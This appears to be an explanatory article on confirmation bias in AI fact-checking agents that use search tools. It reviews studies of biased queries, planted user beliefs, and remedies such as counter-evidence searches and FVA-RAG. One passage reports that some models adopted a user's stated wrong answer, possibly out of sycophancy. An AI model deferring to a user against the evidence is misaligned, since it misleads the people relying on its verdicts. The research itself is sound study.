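# Counter-evidence search and blinded designs for AI verifiers that use search tools

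## How can a verifier with search tools still reach the wrong verdict?

An AI verifier decides whether a claim is true, false or undecided. The claim may come from a news story, a politician's speech or another AI system's answer. Some verifiers rely only on what a language model learned in training. A verifier with search tools can also query a search engine or a document collection, read the documents that look useful and base its verdict on them.

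A verifier's work resembles that of human fact-checkers. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on fact-checking by crowds of non-experts, describes how professionals investigate sources, search for the evidence behind a public claim and then issue a judgment. It names cognitive biases among the causes of error in that process. A verifier that follows the same steps can make similar errors, because it also has to decide what to search for and how to interpret what it finds.

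### From claim to verdict

Most verifiers of this kind work in a loop:

1. The verifier receives a claim.
2. It writes one or more search queries.
3. The search tool returns a ranked list of results, usually with a title and a short snippet for each.
4. The verifier chooses which pages to open.
5. It reads them.
6. It gives a verdict, or goes back and searches again.

Research systems often have only two tools. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), one tool ranks documents by keyword and the other opens a single document in full. Calls to both count towards a fixed limit, and an agent that reaches the limit has to answer with whatever it has found. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a similar set-up, with a log of every query and every article the agent reads, so researchers can trace how it reached an answer.

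Counter-evidence is a document that, read correctly, counts against the claim. To change the verdict, it must appear in the search results (surfacing), be opened by the verifier (opening), and be reflected in the verdict (use). Xiao and Yu record surfacing and opening separately, and they count a document as read only if the agent opens the full text rather than just seeing the snippet. If an agent opens the decisive document and still answers wrongly, better queries would not have prevented the error.

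Two kinds of bias can lead a verifier with search tools to the wrong verdict. Query bias occurs when the claim, or a belief about it, shapes the wording of the verifier's queries so that the search is more likely to return evidence for one side. Interpretation bias occurs when the verifier already leans towards the claim and so reads the evidence as more favourable to it than it otherwise would.

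A prior leaning can also affect which pages a verifier opens. Its queries determine which pages are listed, but it chooses among them by judging their titles and snippets, and that judgment can be biased. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* summarises earlier findings that people look at only the first few search results, prefer those that agree with them, and do not necessarily read even those fairly. In the experiment in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, however, people with a negative bias and low information literacy viewed pages that contradicted their belief less often than a neutral group did, while people with the same bias and high literacy viewed such pages more often.

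### One claim, four searches

An invented example helps to keep these terms apart. The claim is: "City A's 2019 congestion charge cut traffic by 30%."

Suppose that the claim is false. The city's roadside counters recorded a 12% fall in total traffic. The 30% figure comes from a press release about private cars entering the centre during the morning peak, and dozens of news sites copied it without the qualification. A new metro line also opened in 2019. A verifier could search in at least four ways:

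- **In the claim's own words:** "City A 2019 congestion charge cut traffic by 30%". A search tool that matches words or meaning will favour the press release and its copies.
- **For refutation:** "City A congestion charge failed to cut traffic 30%". This may bring up a fact-check or a critical report. It may also bring up opponents of the charge, who would have complained about it whatever the counters recorded.
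- **With a neutral question:** "How did traffic volume in City A change between 2018 and 2020?" The query contains neither the figure nor a direction, and the counter data are a natural match.
- **With rival explanations:** "City A new metro line effect on car traffic 2019", and similar queries about fuel prices or roadworks.

The claim covers both the size of the fall and its cause. The neutral question is good for checking the 30%, but it could easily miss the metro line, which bears on whether the charge caused the fall at all. The refutation-seeking query is biased too, against the claim.

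Searching in a claim's own words is especially risky when the claim began with unreliable publishers. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, discuss "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little credible material to return. Low-quality outlets repeat distinctive phrases across their stories, so readers who search for those phrases find more stories of the same kind.

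Their experiments, all on people, show that searching can make judgments less accurate. In the first study, encouraging participants to search online raised the probability that they would rate a false or misleading article as true by 0.057, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after the search. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to "false". A third study repeated the test three to six months after the articles were published, to give fact-checkers time to respond, and found an effect of about the same size.

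A fifth study randomly assigned people to search or not to search, and used a browser extension to record what they saw. Exposure to low-quality results was associated with greater belief in the false articles, while exposure to high-quality results was not. This evidence is correlational because the study did not randomly assign the quality of the results.

### The arithmetic of the chain

For a false claim, the chance that counter-evidence leads the verifier to reject it is a product of three probabilities:

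P(caught) = P(surfaced) × P(opened, given surfaced) × P(used, given opened)

As an illustration, suppose a search surfaces the counter-evidence to a false claim 80% of the time, the verifier opens what surfaces 90% of the time, and it uses what it opens 90% of the time. All three steps then succeed about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648), so the verifier misses roughly 35 of every 100 false claims, even though no single step fails more than one time in five.

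If the search were perfect and counter-evidence always surfaced, the verifier would catch 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of false claims. Surfacing was the weakest step, so fixing it helps, but 19 false claims in 100 would still get through, and better queries alone could not catch them. The limit is lower when the verifier reads badly. With use at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the original chain catches 36% of false claims, and perfect surfacing raises that only to 45%.

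The formula assumes that counter-evidence exists somewhere in the collection, and it ignores cases where the verifier rejects the claim from memory or from a snippet. It also assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. In practice, extra queries return more results, and a verifier that can open only a few pages will open a smaller share of them. If perfect surfacing lowered the opening rate from 0.9 to 0.75, the product would be about 0.68, hardly better than the starting point.

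The formula also doesn't cover true claims. A verifier that rejected everything would catch every false claim but be useless, so false refutations, in which the verifier rejects a true claim, need to be measured separately.

### What psychologists mean by confirmation bias

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on people. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a widely used review, defines the bias broadly as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Query bias corresponds to the seeking part of that definition and interpretation bias to the interpreting part. Nickerson means an unwitting bias, unlike a lawyer's deliberate case-building, and he reports that it appears even when people have no stake in the answer.

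The classic experiment on how people seek evidence is in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

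Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also fit the true rule, so the answer was always yes and the students grew more confident. Only six of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule.

Wason calculated the ratio of sets students tried that were incompatible with their written reasons to sets that were compatible. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students also tested more sets before committing themselves, 8 on average against 3.68. The amount of testing, rather than the kind, may therefore explain part of the difference between the groups. The same complication arises with AI systems that search more as well as differently.

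Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from results like these. They called the students' habit a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still falsify a hypothesis, because the answer may be no. For the students who guessed "increasing by two", the answer was always yes because Wason's rule was broader than their guess.

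In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising works, testing more television commercials will never reveal the mistake, because they will all succeed. If only prime-time television works, the manufacturer can discover the mistake only by testing television commercials, since everything outside television fails as expected.

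Klayman and Ha also calculated that if a hypothesis picks out the right proportion of cases, p, but not exactly the right cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to falsify it. For a property found in one case in ten, a positive test is nine times as likely to do so. Positive testing is therefore often a sensible way to look for mistakes when the property is rare. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task for language models. They acknowledge this objection but keep Wason's measure, arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad.

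A claim about one city is not a rule about a large set of cases, so the ratio does not carry over directly to search queries. Another of Klayman and Ha's examples is closer to a search query. In earlier experiments, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" This is a poor test because introverts and extroverts give similar answers. A question can still be a good test when the tester expects a yes, such as asking a suspected introvert, "Are you shy?"

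The same holds for City A. The expected answer to the query "City A traffic counters 30% fall 2019" is yes, but the query may well return the table that shows 12%. "Benefits of City A's congestion charge" is more like the party question, because it would return favourable pages whether the claim was true or false. A query is biased if its wording makes evidence for one side more likely to come back, and repeating the claim does not by itself do that.

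Nickerson expresses the underlying idea as a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is near 1, the evidence barely supports the hypothesis even if it fits well, so a reader who checks only the fit will overrate it. For example, if City A's press office would publish a glowing report with probability 0.9 after a 30% fall and 0.8 after a smaller one, finding that report gives a ratio of only 1.125.

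Nickerson cites a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross as an example of interpretation bias. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a wealthy background rated her ability above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor background rated it below. Neither group had searched for evidence, so better queries could not have prevented the difference in their ratings.

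### Five remedies and where they act

The table lists five of the ways designers have proposed to counter these biases, and the step each mainly targets. The last, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), is a procedure from intelligence analysis.

| Remedy | What changes | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory searches for refuting evidence | The verifier must write refutation-seeking queries before it answers | Surfacing |
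| Hiding the claim or draft answer from the searcher (blinding) | The component that writes queries works without the wording or the first answer that could bias it | Surfacing |
| Separate searcher and judge | One component collects documents and another reads them and gives the verdict | Use |
| Several models to write queries | Models with different habits word the searches | Surfacing |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | The verifier rates each item of evidence against several explanations | Use, and surfacing if the explanations prompt new queries |

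Three of the five mainly target surfacing, and none mainly targets opening. The ceiling of 0.81 in the worked example therefore applies to each of those three unless it also changes how the verifier opens or reads pages. Most also tend to add searches or model calls, and a verifier that searched more in its usual way might surface some of the same documents.

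## Does telling an agent to look for contrary evidence make it more accurate?

The easiest way to get a verifier to search for refuting evidence is to add an instruction to its prompt, which requires no second model and no change to the search tool. The instruction helps only if the model follows it and the extra evidence improves the verdict. Designers can also build a separate refutation stage into the software, which runs whether or not the model follows instructions.

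Xiao and Yu gave search agents a wrong belief before the search began, measured how much it hurt performance at each step, and then tested two instructions that might reduce the harm.

### A planted belief and eight tool calls

This experiment used 200 small fictional worlds. For each world, a program filled sentence templates with invented names and facts to write roughly 20 to 30 documents, typically about 17 words long. One question is who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three first-hand records from the time name the right author, three later records credit the same wrong author, and the remaining documents are unrelated.

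The invented names prevent a model from answering from memory. Xiao and Yu also know which answer each document supports, so they can tell whether counter-evidence appeared and whether the agent opened it.

The agent has only a keyword search and a document reader, and it can make at most eight calls in total. Each search returns up to three documents. Reading everything relevant would take all eight calls, with two perfect searches and six calls to open documents.

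In the control condition, the agent receives only the question. In the main comparison, the user adds a sentence that names the wrong author but gives no evidence: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

The table shows results for nine models. Each pair of percentages gives the result without the planted belief, then with it. The last column shows how often the agent still ended with the wrong author in trials where it opened counter-evidence.

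| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence surfaced | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong author chosen after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
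| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Xiao and Yu ran a tenth model, Fable 5, but excluded it because it returned many empty answers, more often in one condition than in the other. In the six models that lost accuracy, the planted belief mostly led to wrong answers and did little to make the models decline to choose.

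### Where each model failed

The two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, failed at the search stage. With the planted belief, their searches returned counter-evidence in far fewer trials. The share of Luna's queries that contained the planted name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. The agents opened nearly all the counter-evidence that their searches did return, and Sol never chose the wrong author in the 66 trials in which it opened counter-evidence.

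Qwen3-Next mostly failed at the next step, opening the counter-evidence. Its searches still surfaced counter-evidence in two-thirds of trials, but it opened that evidence in only 39% of those, compared with 77% without the planted belief. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always surfaced as much counter-evidence as before and opened most of it, but they chose the wrong author more often after reading it. In the previous section's terms, Luna and Sol showed mainly query bias, while the results for the last three models fit interpretation bias.

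That reading is uncertain, because a model can also adopt a user's stated belief when it treats the user as a reliable source, or out of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Xiao and Yu point out that their results fit any of these explanations. When the user named the right author instead, accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 30.5 points. The largest gain was for Luna, which was also the model that a wrong name had hurt most.

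In another condition, the agents had to state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically significant. The result doesn't show that models are unaffected by their own guesses. A model knows nothing about a fictional author, so its guess will probably match neither name in the documents. A real verifier's draft answer usually does match something in the collection, so it is more like the user's belief than this condition suggests.

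### What the two instructions did

Xiao and Yu then kept the wrong belief in place and added one of two sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The first sentence, which they call "seek disconfirming", was: "Before giving a final answer, explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis." The second, "read both sides", has the same opening and requires the agent to "open and read at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen".

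They tried these instructions on five of the models that had lost accuracy, and on Sonnet 4.6, which had not. The figures below are changes in percentage points from the same model's results with the planted belief and no added instruction.

| Model | Seek disconfirming: surfaced | Opened | Accuracy | Read both sides: surfaced | Opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
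| GPT-5.6 Luna | +35.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.5 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +9.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 | −8.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +30.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When told to look for disconfirming evidence, Sol recovered 40 of the 42 points of accuracy it had lost because of the planted belief, and Luna recovered 30 of 43.5. Sol's searches turned up counter-evidence about as often as they had without the planted belief. These results are consistent with the problem lying in the search queries, because both models usually answered correctly once they opened the right documents.

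The instruction to read both sides helped Luna and Sol about half as much. This is likely because it covers only the candidate answers the agent has already seen. If every query contains the name Maren Corvane and every result supports her, the agent can follow the instruction without finding the other author. The instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3-Next's accuracy.

GLM-5's gain is harder to explain. It already opened counter-evidence in nearly three-quarters of trials, and the instruction barely changed that, yet its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. The planted belief had lowered its accuracy by only 21.2 points, so the instruction did more than cancel that effect. It may have changed how the model weighed the documents. It may also have made the model more likely to choose an answer, since GLM-5 had declined to choose in about a fifth of trials even in the control condition.

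With MiniMax, by contrast, the instruction to seek disconfirming evidence brought the opening rate back to the control level of 74.5%, but accuracy fell by a further 10.5 points. The instruction may lead an agent to look for evidence against whatever it believes at the time, even if it has already switched to the right author. But the instruction to read both sides doesn't target the agent's current belief, and it hurt MiniMax slightly more.

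On this evidence, telling an agent to search for disconfirming evidence is a plausible remedy for query bias. All three models whose surfacing or opening of counter-evidence had fallen sharply improved with the instruction. Of the models that read the counter-evidence and still answered wrongly, one improved greatly and one clearly got worse, and a designer could not have predicted from the opening rates which model would improve.

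### How far the results carry

Xiao and Yu describe these instruction tests as exploratory spot checks on selected models. Some features of the set-up probably also make the instruction look more effective than it would in ordinary fact-checking.

The most important is the search tool, which matches keywords. The documents for the two authors deliberately use different vocabularies, so a query that includes the planted name returns documents supporting that name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot separate a preference for one side from simple repetition of a word. A search engine that matched the meaning of the question might return both authors whatever name the query contained. Query bias would then do less harm, and the instruction would help less. Even with the keyword tool, repeating the planted name does not always reduce accuracy. The share of Opus 5's queries that contained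 the name rose from 16% to 29% without a drop in its accuracy.

The documents are also far easier to read than real ones. An agent that opens a 17-word record does not have to find the relevant passage in a long document or decide whether a critical blog post is about the same claim. Every world also contains counter-evidence, whereas in real fact-checking, an agent that has to search for evidence against a true claim may find only weak objections and must recognise them as weak.

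Giving all agents the same limit of eight calls does not guarantee equal searching, either. An agent that would have stopped after three could use the rest once the prompt required another search. A test of whether the wording matters would need a control instruction such as "search once more before answering", which adds a search without specifying what to look for.

The largest gap is that Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only when the user's belief was wrong. They also ran a condition with a correct belief, but without either instruction, so the experiment cannot show how often asking for contrary evidence makes an agent abandon a right answer. Suppose that one user belief in five is wrong and that the instruction adds 30 points of accuracy in those cases, as it did for Luna. This would raise overall accuracy by 6 points (0.2 × 30), but a loss of 7.5 points when the belief is right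 would cancel the gain (0.8 × 7.5 = 6). The study does not show whether the actual loss is smaller or larger than that.

Models that resist a planted belief can still search in an unbalanced way. In a separate experiment with three tool calls, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to hold one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one neutral document, then swapped the order of the first two. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 16.5 points for Sonnet 4.6, 15.0 for Sonnet 5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The user's belief had not harmed any of these three models. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but chose it in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't. When the models received all the evidence in full and didn't need to search, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

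An agent's earlier searches can also keep it from changing direction. A third experiment gave agents a history of ten search steps along a dead end. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after a neutral history of the same length, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models had smaller drops, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Xiao and Yu did not test their two instructions against this problem or the effect of result order. Both problems are common in practice, because search engines always return results in some order and a long investigation always has a history.

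### Language models on Wason's number task

If the instruction works by changing which evidence an agent looks for, the effect should be easiest to see in a task with no documents to interpret. Jhaveri and colleagues used such a task, their version of Wason's number game. The model starts with one example that fits a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "descending", and has 45 rounds of testing. Before each test, it must state its current guess at the rule, and it gets no feedback on that guess.

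Wason's ratio compares the number of tests that break the current guess with the number that fit it, so a score of 1 means equal numbers of each. Without any special instruction, 11 set-ups scored between 0.14 and 0.72, so all of them chose more tests that fit their guess. Six used models that write out long reasoning before answering, and five used models that answer directly. Three Qwen models appeared in both groups.

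Set-ups with higher scores tended to find more rules. But when Qwen3-32B used long reasoning instead of answering directly, it tested its guesses in a more one-sided way (its score fell from 0.50 to 0.14), yet its success rate rose from 33% to 41%.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts adapted from experiments on people. In the first, "Think-in-Opposites", the model picks a feature of the example and tests three numbers that are opposite in that respect. If the example is in descending order, the model might try an ascending set. The second, "Dual-Goal", labels sets that fit the rule DAX and sets that do not MED, and requires the model to work out the rule for each. A failed test is then useful as an example of MED.

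The results depended heavily on the type of model:

| Prompt | Change in success, reasoning models | Change in success, direct-answer models |
|---|---|---|
| Think-in-Opposites | +12.3 points | +6.3 points |
| Dual-Goal | +14.8 points | −6.0 points |

All four changes are statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the six reasoning models alone. Among the direct-answer models, average success was about 19% without a special prompt, and Dual-Goal lowered it to about 13%. These models may struggle to track two rules at once because they cannot reason through them before answering.

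Every condition had the same number of rounds, so extra tests cannot explain the gains, but extra thinking might. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode generated about 1,090 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn in the baseline and about 2,140 with Dual-Goal, and output also increased for most other combinations of reasoning model and prompt. One exception was QwQ-32B with Think-in-Opposites, which generated less text than in the baseline and still improved from 50% to 59%.

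A smaller follow-up casts some doubt on how much the choice of tests matters. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen models a list of possible rules, described them as equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of rule-breaking to rule-fitting tests for the two larger models, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose only from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model improved from 69% to 78%. Across all the combinations, higher ratios still went with higher success.

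#### Training the habit into the model

A designer might prefer a model that tests its guesses without being told to each time, so Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation, in which one model trains on another's output. They collected tests that models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, trained Qwen models to produce the same tests from the ordinary prompt, and evaluated the trained models on new rules.

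Qwen3-32B, trained on its own output in this way, improved from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Training Qwen3-8B on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites output raised it to 59%, but training it on the larger model's ordinary output raised it to 44%, so a good part of the gain came from having a stronger teacher.

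On a different puzzle, training helped the larger model much more than the smaller one. In this "Blicket" task, a model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and under what rule. Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles after training, compared with 57% before training and 86% when it was untrained but given a Think-in-Opposites prompt. The smaller model, trained on its own output, improved only from 32% to 34%.

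The pattern reversed on competition mathematics. The researchers told the models each time an answer was wrong and gave them up to five more attempts. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set after training, compared with 33% before. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Because the models were told about their errors, the test did not measure whether they could notice errors themselves, which is most of a verifier's job.

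Wason's number game also gives more reliable feedback than fact-checking does. Every test receives a true answer, so a single set of numbers can disprove a rule for good. On the web, a document that contradicts a claim may itself be wrong, out of date or about something else, so making more attempts at disproof is more likely to mislead.

### The same advice given to people

Psychologists gave people similar instructions decades earlier, and their results were no more consistent. *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) reports that most attempts to teach people to falsify had failed to improve their performance. The exception was *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving* (Gorman, Latta and Cunningham, 1984), which found that groups told to disconfirm tried to falsify their hypotheses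 more often and did better. Individuals given the same training were also more successful on Wason's task.

Changing the hidden rule removed the benefit. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* (1987), the rule was "the three numbers must be different", which is even broader than Wason's. Participants told to disconfirm their hypotheses proposed more sets that broke them, but did not solve the problem significantly more often. They could not obtain the disconfirming information they needed. Only sets that repeat a number break this rule, and someone testing ideas about order or even numbers may never think to repeat one.

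In much the same way, an agent told to look for contrary evidence can search for reports of failure in City A and still miss the table of traffic counts, which doesn't mention failure.

*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), a doctoral dissertation, tested whether people discover more hidden rules about sequences of playing cards when told to disconfirm their hypotheses, to generate several hypotheses, or to do both. In its first experiment, people told only to disconfirm made fewer confirming plays than a control group but did not discover significantly more rules. People told only to generate several hypotheses improved on neither measure. People given both instructions did discover more rules.

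So did people who worked beside a partner whose task was to disprove their hypotheses. A second experiment gave everyone a partner, to rule out the effect of simply having company. This time the instruction to disconfirm helped on its own, and adding a critical partner brought no detectable gain. In both experiments, a critical partner more than doubled the rate of discovery. Later analysis of the plays suggested that critical partners helped by choosing more informative cards, and perhaps also by lowering the other person's confidence.

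Telling people to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them can also do harm. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt asked twenty science students to work out the laws of motion in a simulated universe. Students given both instructions did significantly worse than those given neither. The sample is tiny, but the task is closer to open-ended research than a card game is, and an early hypothesis in such a task may need some development before it is worth trying to falsify.

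More specific advice has worked better. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reports that a short training session helped more people find Wason's rule, and find it sooner. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted their prompt from this study. A follow-up, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), replaced the training with a simple prompt. The success rate nearly doubled, although participants did not test more sets of numbers.

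Telling a person to "take each property and test its opposite" gives them a method, while "try to prove yourself wrong" leaves them to work out what would count as proof. For City A, the equivalent instruction would be to search for total traffic as well as private cars, the whole day as well as the morning peak, and other changes in the same year. This extrapolation from the number game is reasonable, but neither Branchini's group nor Jhaveri and colleagues tested it on document search.

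### A compulsory search among ten sets of instructions

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions for an AI agent called SkillCheck. The agent builds on an existing fact-checking system, DEFAME, which plans searches, examines the results and then gives a verdict.

The instructions fill ten reference files, on subjects such as writing queries, judging sources and checking quotations. One file, on countering confirmation bias, includes a "mandatory counter-evidence search", standards of impartiality and a self-check before the verdict. But the agent chooses which files, if any, to load at each step, so the search is mandatory only if the agent loads that file.

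SkillCheck was more accurate than DEFAME on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from fact-checking organisations, where each claim comes with a fixed collection of documents to search. On 491 claims, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8% with GPT-4o and from 69.4% to 74.2% with the smaller GPT-4o-Mini. Two other models gained 3.0 and 2.2 points, but the 2.2-point gain was not statistically significant. On 199 claims that the agent checked on the open web, three models improved by 5.6 to 7.0 points.

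Chen and colleagues did not test the counter-evidence rule on its own. They compared the full set of instructions with no instructions, with the agency's raw guidelines, and with separate sets for searching and judging. Using the instructions only during the search produced gains of 3.0 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Mini. Better searching therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but any of the ten files could be responsible. A direct test would record how often agents load the confirmation-bias file, then remove it and leave the other nine in place.

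Another complication in the comparison with DEFAME is that SkillCheck gave the model much more text. With GPT-4o, the average input per claim was more than 26,000 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for DEFAME. Chen and colleagues also list more queries for SkillCheck in each of the three cases they describe in detail. In the two cases that SkillCheck got right and DEFAME got wrong, the useful guidance was to search for official records and to verify a quotation separately from the events around it, neither of which is a search for refuting evidence.

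In the third case, the instructions introduced an error. The claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, and the benchmark counts it as supported. DEFAME accepted it because its sources gave figures of 53% to 54%. SkillCheck ran more searches for an official statistic for 2020, failed to find one, and changed the verdict to "not enough evidence".

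## What does a separate search for counter-evidence add to a retrieval pipeline?

A designer can make the search for contrary evidence a fixed step in the program instead of asking the model to do it. Most systems that do this extend retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for documents related to a question and a language model answers from them. The extra search comes after the first answer, which the system treats as a draft to test.

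FVA-RAG and CounterRefine, which both search separately for counter-evidence, have outperformed their baselines. But the extra step adds new queries, more documents, another model call and a rule for replacing the draft answer, any of which could explain the gain.

### FVA-RAG: trying to falsify the draft

Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, starts from a weakness of ordinary search. A search tool ranks documents by their similarity to the query, so a question with a false premise tends to bring up documents that share the premise. A search for the health benefits of eating glass, for instance, may return satire and old myths. FVA-RAG tries to correct for this in six steps:

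1. The system searches with the user's question, and GPT-4o writes a draft answer from the results.
2. A language model writes "kill queries" based on the question and the draft. These look for negations, retractions and authoritative refutations.
3. The same search tool runs the kill queries and returns a second set of passages.
4. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text contradicts another, reads each of these passages beside the draft. It gives passage *j* a probability *p_j* of contradicting the draft.
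5. The system takes the highest of these probabilities as its contradiction score, s = max p_j. If s is below 0.5, the draft stands.
6. If s is 0.5 or higher, GPT-4o writes a new answer from both sets of passages. Its prompt tells it to acknowledge that the draft was wrong, to base the correction on the counter-evidence, and to answer conservatively if the evidence is insufficient.

Suppose the draft says that City A's congestion charge cut traffic by 30%. A kill query might be "City A congestion charge 30% traffic claim debunked". If it returns a passage with the roadside counts, which show a 12% fall, that passage should score well above 0.5 and trigger a revision.

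Because the score is a maximum, one passage is enough to reject a draft, even if many others support the draft. The score also does not account for the reliability of the source. More searching therefore produces more false alarms as well as more counter-evidence. If the smaller model wrongly gave 5% of harmless passages a score of at least 0.5, and its errors were independent, three harmless passages would trigger a needless revision 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and six would trigger one 26% of the time.

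Ravishankara tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The comparison systems were Self-RAG, in which the model checks whether its documents are relevant and support its answer, and CRAG, which can search again when the first results look poor. Ravishankara rebuilt both with prompts for GPT-4o rather than using the original trained models.

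All the systems searched the same stored collections of search snippets rather than the live web. Each could make at most two searches per question, with three passages from each search. FVA-RAG uses one search on the draft, which leaves one for a kill query. Judging by the file names, the standard collection leaves out the results of kill queries and the enriched one includes them.

| System | Standard collection | Enriched collection |
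|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.11% | 72.22% |
| CRAG | 71.36% | 73.93% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.80% | 80.05% |
| Drafts that FVA-RAG revised | 24.5% | 29.3% |

On the enriched collection, FVA-RAG was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, and wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. Against CRAG, the counts were 107 and 57. These differences are too large to be chance. They were slightly larger on the standard collection, with counts of 133 and 62 against Self-RAG and 117 and 48 against CRAG.

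### How much of that gain comes from the kill queries?

Adding counter-evidence to the collection raised FVA-RAG's accuracy by only 0.25 points, or two of 817 questions, although it revised 39 more drafts. The gain should have been larger if FVA-RAG did better because it found more counter-evidence. The comparison systems, which write no kill queries, gained more from the same change: 1.1 points for Self-RAG and 2.6 for CRAG.

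The large gain on the standard collection shows that FVA-RAG does not depend on documents that only a refuting search would have gathered. Kill queries could still help by moving debunking articles up the rankings. The standard collection probably already contains plenty of these, because an ordinary search on a famous myth often finds articles about why it is false.

The results by category raise a more serious doubt. On the enriched collection, Self-RAG answered 10 of the 21 questions about myths and fairytales correctly and FVA-RAG answered 18, a net gain of eight. But FVA-RAG revised only five drafts in that category, so at least three of the eight must have come from drafts it left unchanged. The 26 questions on the paranormal follow the same pattern, with a net gain of eight and only six revisions. In these categories, FVA-RAG's unrevised drafts were already better than Self-RAG's answers.

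Ravishankara does not report scores for the drafts before revision, which would show what ordinary RAG achieves with the same model and documents. No version of the system keeps the contradiction check but replaces the kill query with a second ordinary search. Without these two comparisons, the 6 to 9 points could come from the refuting queries, the contradiction check, the revision prompt or a weak reconstruction of the rival systems.

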